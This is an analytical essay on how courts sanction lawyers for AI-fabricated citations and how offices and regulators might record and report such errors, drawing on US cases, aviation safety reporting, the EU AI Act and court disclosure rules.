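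### Admission and punishment in 100 cases

Feldman's August 2026 review of 100 US cases comes closest to measuring the effect of candour. Lawyers who promptly admitted the error suffered serious consequences much less often, while those who shifted the blame, gave misleading explanations or repeated the misconduct after a warning suffered them substantially more often. But nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence, which leaves candour little room to help in the worst cases. Feldman has released only a summary, which gives no percentages.

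The association doesn't show that admitting an error makes judges lenient, because candid lawyers may have made smaller errors. A lawyer with two bad citations in a routine motion can admit them with little risk, while one who has filed fifteen invented cases may fear losing their licence and say as little as possible.

Lawyers who admit their errors could be punished much less often only because their errors were less serious. Suppose that 50 lawyers made grave errors and 50 made minor ones, and that judges severely punish 90% of the grave errors and 30% of the minor ones, whatever the lawyer says afterwards. If 10 lawyers in the first group and 35 in the second admit the error promptly, judges will severely punish 43% of those who admitted it and 74% of those who did not, even though candour changed nobody's penalty. A fairer comparison would match lawyers whose errors were equally serious,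 though with 100 cases the groups would be small.

It is also hard to tell from court orders whether a good explanation reduces the penalty, because the judge who sets the penalty also describes the lawyer's behaviour. A judge who has already decided to be lenient has a reason to mention the apology. A lawyer who files more false citations after a warning has committed a further offence, so a heavier penalty is little evidence of how much a good explanation helps.

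### A price for each false citation

Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried to make penalties more predictable. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) set penalties of $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for an invented quotation or a misstatement of the law. The brief in that case had two invented citations and one invented statement of law, so the lawyer owed $2,000. Lagesen considered these amounts reasonable for what appeared to be a first offence.

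The lawyer apologised without clearly explaining what had happened. Lagesen wrote that this gave the court "little reason to think that the conduct will not recur, absent sanctions". The lack of a clear explanation therefore helped persuade her that a penalty was necessary, but it did not affect the amount.

Nine days later a federal magistrate judge in Oregon, Mark Clarke, adopted the same prices in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Joanne Couvrette was suing two of her brothers over a family winery. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was from California and represented her for free. Between January and May 2025 her side filed three briefs containing false material. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) sets out how Clarke reached the fine:

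| What Clarke counted | Number | Price each | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases | 15 | $500 | $7,500 |
| Invented quotations from real cases | 7 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Invented quotation from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a legal reference work | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | 23 | | $15,500 |

Clarke did not impose separate fines for three more invented quotations, which the briefs attributed to cases that don't exist. Including them would have raised the total to $18,500. Leaving them out is defensible because the fine already covered the invented cases. But a quotation makes an invented case more convincing than a bare citation does, so even a simple schedule of fines requires some judgment about what to count.

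Unlike the part of the penalty in the table, the rest depended on how Brigandi behaved once the other side had noticed the false cases. The defendants pointed out the first two on 4 April. Brigandi's side filed a list of corrections that did not mention them, then a further brief with six more false cases. In late May it filed amended briefs that left out the false cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. In one place, it kept an invented quotation and removed only the quotation marks.

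Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that he also thought the silence of Couvrette and Brigandi "speaks volumes". He dismissed Couvrette's $12 million claims and barred her from bringing them again, partly because of unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. He also made the lawyers pay $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees. The fine from the price list was only 14% of the $110,204.38 total. Brigandi has since told the court that he never used AI and asked it to dismiss the sanctions order.

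Clarke gave another reason for adding the fees. He wrote that lawyers "weigh risks and rewards for a living" and that one who knows the price of a false citation might decide that leaving the research to a chatbot is worth the risk.

The arithmetic supports him. Liu and colleagues found a 6.57% error rate for GPT-5.1, so a lawyer who files one of its citations unchecked faces an expected fine of about $33, even if somebody catches every false one. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour earns that in under seven minutes, less time than it takes to read most judgments. Newer models may make fewer errors, which would lower the expected fine further. The calculation leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

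### What the price leaves out

An opponent who has to expose false citations also loses money. In *Williams v. Honl*, Lagesen (April 2026) ordered one side's lawyers to pay the other side $8,044.25 in legal fees. Charging a flat $500 per invented case also ignores how much the argument depends on that case, and whether the lawyer lied about it or corrected it the next morning.

The Oregon court considered candour in March 2026, when it fined a lawyer in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reprints much of the decision. The brief had at least 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations, for which the fine at the *Ringo* rates would have been at least $16,500. The judges capped it at $10,000, a reduction of at least 39%, because the lawyer had explained in detail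 how the errors happened, had reportedly introduced new office procedures, and had answered the show-cause order before the court decided *Ringo*.

This was generous, because he had kept quiet for seven months. The opposing lawyer had emailed him about the citations in April 2025 and mentioned them in a footnote to the next brief. He did not answer the email or correct the citations in his own reply. He acknowledged the problem only when the judges questioned him in person that November, and he never explained the delay.

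The lawyer's account of the error was detailed but hard to verify. He said his staff had searched the web after finding little in the legal databases, and had copied the citations from a page that he could no longer find. The judges accepted this account for the purpose of setting the penalty, but said they did not necessarily accept all of it as fact. If courts reduce penalties for detailed accounts without verifying them, anyone who can write a plausible account can get a reduction. A court that wants to reward new procedures could instead postpone part of the fine and cancel that part once the lawyer produces records showing that someone has followed the procedures for six months.

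### A full admission that still cost three lawyers their case

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama removed three lawyers from the case over false citations in two motions, even though they had admitted the error within days. The lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added five false citations to the motions without checking them. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, checked Reeves's additions only for grammar and typos before filing. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, had skimmed one motion and not read the other, but his name was on both.

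Judge Anna Manasco demanded an explanation on a Friday. By Monday the lawyers had admitted that the citations came from ChatGPT and that nobody had verified them. Reeves later asked her not to punish his colleagues for his error.

Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She also ordered them to send her decision to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every case they had pending. Butler Snow had argued that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it, because a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. She also refused to count embarrassing press coverage as part of the punishment.

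Butler Snow's response did count in its lawyers' favour, though. It paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to look for further false citations. Morgan Lewis had 28 lawyers check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and they found no others that were fabricated. Manasco wrote that this work and Butler Snow's own review reassured her that she did not need to suspend the three lawyers from practising in her district. She did not sanction Butler Snow itself, partly because it had warned its lawyers about AI errors as early as June 2023.

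An outside review is a better basis for leniency than an apology, because the reviewer could have found more errors. It is also very expensive. A solo lawyer can't hire 28 other lawyers, but could pay one outsider to check every citation in the past year's filings. Courts that give credit for such reviews should scale their expectations to the size of the practice.

Lunsford's case shows how frankness can count against the speaker. About three hours after Manasco's order, he asked to be excused from the hearing, and he later admitted that he had not looked into the citations before asking. He had already written that he would not expect Cranford to check citations added by a senior lawyer, and at the hearing he explained that his team often reused legal passages from earlier briefs. Manasco concluded that Lunsford did almost nothing to ensure that his team's motions were true, and she relied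 on this in finding that his conduct was equivalent to bad faith.

That conclusion was fair on the evidence, and trying to skip the hearing was a serious mistake. But his description of how the team worked was the most useful part of the explanation for preventing another error, and the firm widened its search after hearing it. If lawyers learn from this case that describing their normal practice makes the penalty worse, the next lawyer may say only "I should have read it, and I'm sorry". A court has little choice about using what it hears. An employer can avoid the problem by having one person collect the account to repair the procedure and another decide on discipline, and by giving some protection to people who report errors.

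### Local counsel who took responsibility

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient. According to Law360 Pulse's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing authorities invented by AI, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel (a locally licensed lawyer who works with lawyers from elsewhere), said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

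Timothy Murphy, the local counsel in *Couvrette*, did much worse. He told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs with the false citations. This was a poor defence, because Clarke punished him for failing to take part, ordering him to pay 15% of the defendants' fees, or $14,205.66.

The Delaware lawyer took responsibility, but he also had a believable excuse, and the late arrival of the brief may have done more to save him. Lunsford also took responsibility and had not written the false passages either, yet he was removed from the case. He was a supervisor with more control over the work, and his judge had concluded that fines were not working.

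The Delaware judge found a violation but waived the penalty, which is a useful approach whatever the reason for the leniency. It keeps the signer's duty intact and leaves a record, so the lawyer can't claim a clean history next time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas similarly found in a patent case that all five lawyers who signed defective filings had broken Rule 11, but it released one of them from further sanctions.

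### Leniency for correcting, severity for hiding

In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, argue that Manasco went too far. They point out that two of the three lawyers did not know ChatGPT had been used, that the motions were routine, and that the opposing side lost little beyond the time it spent exposing the errors. They would have given each lawyer a different and generally lighter penalty.

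They compare the case with *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which lawyers from two large firms filed a brief with false citations. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, questioned two of the citations. The lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with the other false material still in it. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and denied the request they had made for their client, but he did not punish or name the individual lawyers because he found their admissions "full, fair, and sincere". On these facts, the *Lacey* lawyers handled the first warning worse than Butler Snow's lawyers did, but were treated more leniently.

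Artigliere and Hamilton suggest making sanctions more consistent by having judges rate each case high, medium or low on harm, on culpability, on remediation and candour, and on the need for deterrence. Several high ratings would justify a heavier sanction. The scheme needs fixing, because a lawyer who corrected everything at once would seem to deserve a high rating for remediation, which should make the sanction lighter. It also gives no weights, so two judges could agree on every rating and still impose different penalties. But it would require judges to say how much candour had counted.

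Their argument about harm is less convincing. The false citations in *Johnson* did little damage because the opposing lawyers looked them up. If courts set penalties by the harm left after someone else has caught the error, careless lawyers benefit from their opponents' diligence.

Leniency is most clearly useful before anyone else has noticed the error. Suppose a lawyer finds an invented case in a brief filed last month and thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will spot it. If the penalty for being caught is $10,000, keeping quiet costs $3,000 on average, so a lawyer who thinks only of money will own up if the penalty for doing so is below $3,000. Once the other side has pointed out the error, discovery is almost certain and a much smaller discount is enough. So it makes sense to give most of the discount for a correction that nobody prompted, some for an immediate correction after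 an opponent's warning, and little for an admission that comes only after a judge asks. On that scale, the lawyer in *Doiban* would have lost most of his discount by staying silent for seven months.

Harsher penalties also help, provided they punish concealment. If the penalty for being caught doubled to $20,000, owning up would be worthwhile whenever the penalty for doing so was below $6,000. Courts already do something like this. Vaquill quotes a June 2026 statement by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about its discipline in *Lnu v. Blanche*, which included a six-month suspension. The court said the severity "is owed to this repeated failure of candor". By contrast, NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* describes an Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a firm satisfied the court by promptly acknowledging two false citations and taking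 steps to put things right.

Judges who reward candour have to look past apologetic language. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that a Florida lawyer claimed to "own" his mistakes in a response that Judge Sheri Polster Chappell called "as colossal a collection of excuses and projection" as she had seen in 25 years. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes a Delaware state case in which a lawyer filed a corrected brief, removing quotation marks but leaving other errors in place. He or she attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, then accused the other side of exploiting the mistakes. In *Lnu*, the judges said that replacing a false case with a real one is not adequate disclosure unless the lawyer says the first was a hallucination.

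Excuses and candour should affect the penalty separately. A true excuse may reduce the blame for the original error, but it should earn nothing if it covers the wrong dates. Candour concerns what the person did afterwards, and someone who was ill can still hide the error. Brigandi spent most of July 2025 in hospital, and Clarke did not question the doctor's credibility. But the stay began five weeks after the amended briefs, and Clarke found that the doctor's declaration did not explain Brigandi's later conduct.

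### What rising case counts show about deterrence

Manasco justified her severe sanctions by pointing to the number of earlier cases. "If fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents," she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." The number has kept growing since. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database by mid-October 2026 were from that year. Five months after *Ringo*, *AI fabrications in legal filings grow in Oregon, US* (Martinez and Frost, 2026) reported that the state bar's general counsel said invented citations had become more common. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* also mentions an increasing number of such filings.

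These figures show that existing penalties have not stopped the problem. They don't show that penalties have no effect, because the number of lawyers using AI has grown too. If, for example, AI-assisted briefs rose from 100,000 to 400,000 a year while the cases rose from 900 to 1,800, the number of cases per brief would have halved. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs there are. Also, more than half of the database's US entries involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose.

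Artigliere and Hamilton make the opposite mistake when they call the cases a small fraction of the millions of documents filed each year. Many of those documents cite no case law or involve no AI, and the count excludes errors that nobody caught. Such errors could still appear in a worrying fraction of the briefs that lawyers draft with AI.

The delay between filing and sanction also makes the counts harder to interpret. The lawyer in *Doiban* filed his brief in November 2024, and the court sanctioned him in March 2026. His case counts toward the 2026 total, but no penalty announced in 2025 could have deterred him. Anyone testing whether the Oregon penalties deter lawyers should therefore sort cases by the date of the filing.

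Deterrence also requires the filer to suspect that something may be wrong. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that plaintiffs filed a declaration with at least four more nonexistent cases less than 12 hours after receiving an order about false citations. They had strong reason to be careful and little to gain from citing more false cases. People who believe the software, or who think they have already checked, are not weighing a $500 fine against the time saved, so raising the fine to $5,000 may not change what they do.

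A better test would be to take random samples of lawyers' briefs filed before and after December 2025, in Oregon and in a similar state without set penalties, and look up every citation. If the share of false citations fell further in Oregon, the penalties would be the most likely reason. The samples would also include errors that no opponent or judge had noticed.

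## Writing an incident report that goes beyond the explanation

A penalty deals with one person, but other people can learn from the error only if somebody writes it down. The quickest way to fill in the form is to copy the first explanation into the "cause" box. If the entry reads, "Because of a tight deadline, the associate did not check the citations," a reader a year later can't tell whether anyone confirmed that the deadline was tight, or that the associate would have checked without it.

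A better report separates facts, explanation and analysis. The facts section might record that the associate's research history shows no search for any of the cited cases. The explanation section would record that the associate told a partner on 3 May that there had been no time. Somebody else would sign and date the analysis, which might note that the associate had three weeks to write the brief and that the history shows no searches for four earlier briefs either, so the deadline probably wasn't the cause. If the investigator later finds a second research account, they can revise the analysis without changing the associate's explanation.

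Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows the danger of recording an explanation as the cause. According to the employment department, Deloitte's staff first blamed the false references on bad transcription. An incident report that listed this as the cause would not have mentioned AI.

### The fields, in order

1. What the AI output said. Copy the false passage word for word and put the true source beside it. "Citation error" is too vague to show whether a search for the case name would have exposed the problem.
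2. Which tool and version produced it, and on what date. Liu and colleagues found false-citation rates between about 1% and 25% across versions of ChatGPT, so the product's name is not enough. Save the prompt history too.
3. Who had to check it. Name the person and the instruction that gave them the job. If two people each name the other, record both answers.
4. What check that person did, and the proof. Attach the verification record. If there isn't one, write "no evidence of a check", which is a weaker statement than "nobody checked".
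5. Who found the error, when and how. If a colleague caught it before the document went out, one of the office's checks worked. If the other side's lawyer caught it, none did.
6. Each version of the explanation, with its date, in the speaker's own words and with the question that prompted it.
7. The conditions at the time, such as workload, staffing and deadlines. Take these from calendars and time sheets, and add the same figures for an ordinary week.
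8. The correction. Say who told the people affected and when, what changed in the document, and what record any new procedure will leave.

The explanation comes sixth so that the investigator can fill in the first five fields before reading it. Someone who already believes that the deadline was to blame may look only for evidence about the deadline. Every field should accept both "unknown" and "nobody asked", because a later reader may still be able to investigate a question that nobody asked.

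### Incident 1453

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Its *Incident 1453* (2026) covers *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the lawyer Heather Hersh blamed online case summaries for false quotations in her brief. The table compares the entry with the court order it ultimately depends on.

| Field | AI Incident Database | Elrod's order | What an overseer would still need |
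|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "Fabricated legal support", with no examples | All 16 false quotations and five other misstatements | The original output, to see what Hersh changed |
| Tool and version | "Large language models" | Not identified | The product, version and prompt history |
| Who had to check | No field, though the entry names Hersh as the user | Hersh, the only lawyer who signed | Whether anyone else at the firm read the brief |
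| Check and proof | No field, though the description calls the output unverified | Hersh described no check, so the court concluded there was none | Her search history before filing |
| Discovery | Dated 18 December 2025, with no finder named | Apparently the court, about three months after filing | How the court noticed, and whether the other side already had |
| Explanations | No field | Two responses, quoted in part | Both responses in full |
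| Conditions | No field | Nothing on workload | Hersh's deadlines and caseload that September |
| Correction | A $2,500 sanction | The sanction, with no mention of a corrected brief | Whether the firm now checks citations, and its records of doing so |

The entry uses the date of the show-cause order, but the incident happened in early September, according to an editor's note. Anyone who used the date field to study how long errors go unnoticed would conclude that this one was discovered on the day it happened.

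The list of those harmed is also unreliable. It calls the client James Fletcher, but his name is Robert. It includes Experian and omits Bridgecrest, the lender whose brief Hersh misquoted. Fletcher had little at stake in this appeal, because the dispute was over about $33,000 in legal fees that a lower court had ordered his lawyers to pay. The Fifth Circuit cancelled that order in January 2026, so the lawyers won the appeal despite the false brief.

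Software assigned the entry's risk labels, which give the main cause as "Human" and the intent as "Unintentional". Neither label shows whether the firm had no citation check or had one that Hersh skipped. The page also suggests similar incidents, chosen by comparing texts: a case of defamation by autocomplete and two wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. These would not help anyone looking for a pattern in how lawyers check citations.

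The database's editors work from published accounts, in this case four articles, so they can't record details that nobody asked about. The entry is still useful for learning that the case exists. Even the court order doesn't identify the tool or describe the lawyer's workload, because the judges were deciding whether to punish her and didn't need to work out how her office should change.

The field for explanations should also show who or what drafted each one. Elrod thought it likely that Hersh had also used AI to write her response to the show-cause order. A chatbot can write a fluent account of a check that never happened, and a person who reads it before signing may come to remember events that way. The investigator should therefore get at least one version of the explanation in conversation.

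### Getting people to report

An incident form is useless if nobody fills it in, and hospitals have struggled for years to get staff to report. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that staff had used their hospitals' incident systems to report only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not think of the event as something to report. An AI error that a colleague catches in time is even easier to dismiss, yet reporting it matters because court records leave out such cases.

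Aviation has the best-known remedy, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the US pilots' association AOPA, the programme followed a 1974 airline crash whose investigators found that people in the aviation system were not sharing information. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, sets out the current rules in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It decided that people would report more freely to another organisation, so pilots, mechanics, controllers and others send their reports to the space agency NASA.

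Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask follow-up questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also removes anything that could identify the other people involved. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigators, with the names left in.

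The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a formal finding against the person. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
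- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

An office could copy much of this, including NASA's sensible practice of asking its questions before removing the names. *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) reports that one pilot can't gain immunity for another by filing a joint report, and that NASA prefers separate reports anyway because they give a fuller picture of the event. The lawyer who drafted a brief and the one who signed it should likewise write separate accounts, ideally before comparing notes.

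The hardest part of the system to copy is having an outside body receive the reports. NASA (2021) lists independence among the system's principles and calls it necessary for building trust. In a small law firm, the partner who reads the incident report may also decide who keeps their job, so a promise of confidentiality means little. A professional insurer or a bar association could fill NASA's role for many small firms.

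### Does protection raise reporting?

AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver of penalties. This suggests that immunity motivates some of them, but it doesn't show how many would have reported without it.

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported their own errors. Reports rose from a small number a year to hundreds in the first year of the new system. However, the same reform made it an offence not to report, so protection can't explain the whole increase. The increase also doesn't mean that flying became safer.

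The hospital figures suggest a different obstacle. Immunity doesn't help a nurse or a lawyer who doesn't realise that an event is reportable, so an office also needs a plain rule for what to report. The rule could cover "any false statement from an AI tool that got past the person who had to check it, even if somebody caught it later".

### Just culture, and the charge that immunity shelters the careless

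Many airlines and hospitals handle reported errors under a just culture, a safety policy that treats honest error, risky behaviour and recklessness differently. A lawyer who opens every case but misreads one page has made an honest error, and the usual response is to support the person and review the procedure. A lawyer who stopped opening cases because the software had been right for months has drifted into risky behaviour, which calls for coaching and removing whatever made the shortcut attractive. A lawyer who files the same citations again after an opponent has said the cases don't exist is reckless and should expect discipline.

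Most failed checks of AI output probably belong in the middle group, since automation bias grows as people get used to a machine that is usually right. Evidence of what people checked and what warnings they had already received is a better basis for sorting them than their explanations. Managers may be tempted to rely on the explanations because "I had no idea it could do that" sounds like honest error.

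Someone who never checks anything could file a report to escape punishment, but ASRS's conditions exclude the worst cases. Hersh would have failed them because a magistrate judge had found her reckless in another case only months earlier. The Oregon lawyer in *Doiban*, who ignored an opponent's warning for seven months, would have failed them too.

The objection is still partly right. "Inadvertent" covers carelessness as well as bad luck, so a careless pilot with a clean record does avoid the penalty. In return, the FAA gets information. Suppose ten people in an office let a false citation through each year, and only two admit it. If protection raises this to six, the office gives up two penalties and learns of four more errors. That is a good exchange if nobody would otherwise have discovered those four, but a poor one if opponents would have exposed them all within a week.

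ASRS gives no immunity for accidents, and an office could similarly limit protection to errors caught before they did harm, because a patient whose cancer treatment started nine months late is owed more than the knowledge that others will learn from the error. The FAA states that filing with NASA does not replace any other report a person has to make. Similarly, a lawyer who reports a false citation in confidence must still correct it with the court and tell the client.

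### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Some organisations have a legal duty to report AI errors. In the European Union it comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. A provider must tell national authorities about any serious incident. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of the AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

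- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a violation that affects people across several countries.

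Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to have no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the FPF, a privacy research group, confirms that amendments passed in July did not move the Act's general start date. However, the text of those amendments, from the Council of the EU (2026), postpones the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Older pages, including the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), give only the August 2026 date.

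It is uncertain whether the duty to report covers a failed human check. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that an AI system can cause harm indirectly, for example when a faulty image analysis leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. In another example, the system rates a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that "otherwise would have been easily identified". In both examples the human check fails as well as the software, but the next paragraph excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users".

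Much therefore depends on whether a doctor's trust in a wrong result is unexpected. The experiments on automation bias suggest that it isn't, since trained doctors and experienced radiologists regularly trust wrong results. A provider that would prefer not to report has a reason to argue that such trust is unexpected.

Even a reportable case may produce little information about the check, because the provider writes the report and may know nothing about how the hospital reviews scans. The provider's investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action, but Article 73 does not require it to find out who had to check the result or what they did. The hospital has a separate duty to inform the provider, within 24 hours according to the draft, but that part of the Act has been postponed.

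Doctors and lawyers mostly fall outside Article 73. Software that reads scans is usually a medical device, and under this article the provider of such a device reports only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported under the EU's medical device rules, which the draft quotes as including "use-error due to ergonomic features". That would cover a warning hidden in a confusing display, but probably not a radiologist who saw a clear display and looked too briefly. For legal work, the high-risk list covers AI intended to help courts research and apply the law, but not a lawyer's chatbot, so a European equivalent of Hersh would have triggered no report.

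The July amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger role. The office will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive serious incident reports, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future AI incidents may not be reportable.

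Two of Article 73's procedural rules would suit any office. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so nobody has to guess the cause to meet a deadline. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission counts changes to log files as such alterations. A law firm could likewise copy the prompt history and every draft before anyone changes or deletes them.

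### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors may report but don't have to.

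The American rule comes closer than the European one to covering a failed check, because it expressly includes user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm. If scan-reading software misses a nodule, the radiologist misses it too, and the delay seriously injures the patient, the hospital may well have to report it. The hospital must describe the event and the device's part in it, but need not state who had to look at the scan independently or whether it allowed time for that.

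The rule also applies only to devices. A general chatbot that a doctor consults about a diagnosis usually isn't one, so whether the same mistake is reportable can depend on which product the doctor used.

### A proposal to make US courts report sanctions

US courts have no central record of penalties for AI errors. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, proposes one in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026). He wants Congress to amend the law on judicial statistics so that the courts' administrative office must publish figures on AI-related sanctions and fee awards. The office already publishes yearly statistics on sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, and Roberts says this has not interfered with judges' independence.

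An official count would help because the existing ones are easy to misread. On 20 February 2026, Roberts put the number of publicly reported US cases at more than 550. Two days earlier, Elrod had cited 239 cases from Charlotin's database. Her figure covers only lawyers, so people representing themselves probably account for much of the gap, but a reader who saw only one of the numbers could badly misjudge how often lawyers do this.

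Roberts hopes the data would show whether larger fines deter lawyers and whether the problem is concentrated in certain courts or fields. It could help show where the problem is concentrated, though a court with many sanctions may just have stricter judges. Deterrence is harder to measure without knowing how many briefs lawyers write with AI. The data would also leave out warnings and any excuses that a judge accepted.

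Every case in such a count would involve a failed human check, but the total could not show how the checks failed. Congress could fix this with little effort by having the court submit a few extra facts with each sanction, such as the tool used, who found the error, how long after filing they found it, and whether anyone had opened the cited cases. Judges often know most of this by the time they write the order. Having to report the tool would also give them a reason to ask about it, which might have supplied one of the facts missing from *Fletcher*.

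## Rules on disclosing AI use in advance

A central record of sanctions helps only after a false citation has reached a judge. Many courts have tried to prevent the excuse "I did not know" by requiring a statement about AI with every filing. Some require filers to disclose that they used AI. Others require them to certify that a human checked the AI's output, or that the filing is accurate regardless of the tools used.

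### What each rule does to an excuse

In the Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court, a brief prepared with generative AI must carry a disclosure on its first page under a set heading, and the judge may then ask which parts the AI prepared (Yeary, 2026, Drug and Device Law blog). Courts are still adopting such rules. The superior court of Cherokee County, Georgia, adopted one in October 2026 after someone used AI to draft motions in a murder case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

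Disclosure makes it harder to deny later that AI was involved. To disclose honestly, the signer also has to ask whoever drafted the brief whether they used AI. The Hawaii lawyer who hired another attorney and could not tell the court whether that attorney had used AI would have had to find out before filing.

But a lawyer can disclose AI use and check nothing, so lawyers under a disclosure rule can still make every excuse about checking. They can also still say they didn't know a product contained AI. The Louisiana lawyer who didn't know this about Westlaw Precision would have omitted the disclosure in good faith.

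A disclosure takes a minute to write, but it becomes less useful as AI use grows. If nine briefs in ten carry one, it does little to help a judge choose which to check. Judge Gabriel Fuentes, in Chicago, withdrew his order on AI because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Western District of North Carolina went further and required lawyers to certify with every brief that they had not used AI. That rule prohibits careful use as well as careless use, and it gives anyone who used AI anyway a reason to lie.

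Nina Wang, the Colorado judge who fined Mike Lindell's lawyers, requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign an AI certification. If they used generative AI, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires each of them to certify that the filer "or another human" personally reviewed the AI's language for accuracy, and that all the citations refer to real authorities.

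Someone who has certified that the cases are "non-fictitious" can hardly claim not to know that AI invents cases, and a lawyer who pleads lack of time would be admitting to a false certificate. Requiring everyone to sign also weakens the excuse that a colleague was responsible, although the words "another human" still allow each signer to assume that somebody else did the reading. Signers can also still say, "I looked at the case and it seemed to fit."

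This is also the main drawback of such a rule, because a lawyer who skipped the check has two offences to confess instead of one, which makes a prompt confession less attractive. The certificate also matters only if somebody used AI. Khalid Parvaiz, the Ontario lawyer whose factum contained quotations that the judge could not find in the cited cases, denied using it. Under a rule like Wang's, the judge would have had to decide whether Parvaiz had used AI before deciding whether he had broken the rule.

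An accuracy rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) changed the state's court rules so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which the signer would represent that they had verified the filing's accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated".

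The Florida and Texas texts are stricter than Rule 11, under which signers vouch only for what they know after a reasonable inquiry. Both keep a similar qualification for the claim that a filing has good grounds, but not for the claim that its citations are real. A signer who sincerely believed an invented case was real has therefore still made a false representation, whether they blame a paralegal, a chatbot or a research database.

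Sincerity can still affect the penalty. Neither state would require judges to impose a penalty. Under the Texas proposal, judges would presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before dismissing a case, they would have to try a lesser sanction or explain why it would not be enough.

Honest misreading is the excuse most likely to work under an accuracy rule. Florida's wording may not cover citing a real case for something it did not decide, a common problem in Charlotin's database. Texas's wording mentions holdings, but an official comment excludes disputes about how to interpret an authority, so a lawyer who misdescribed a case could argue that the description was an interpretation.

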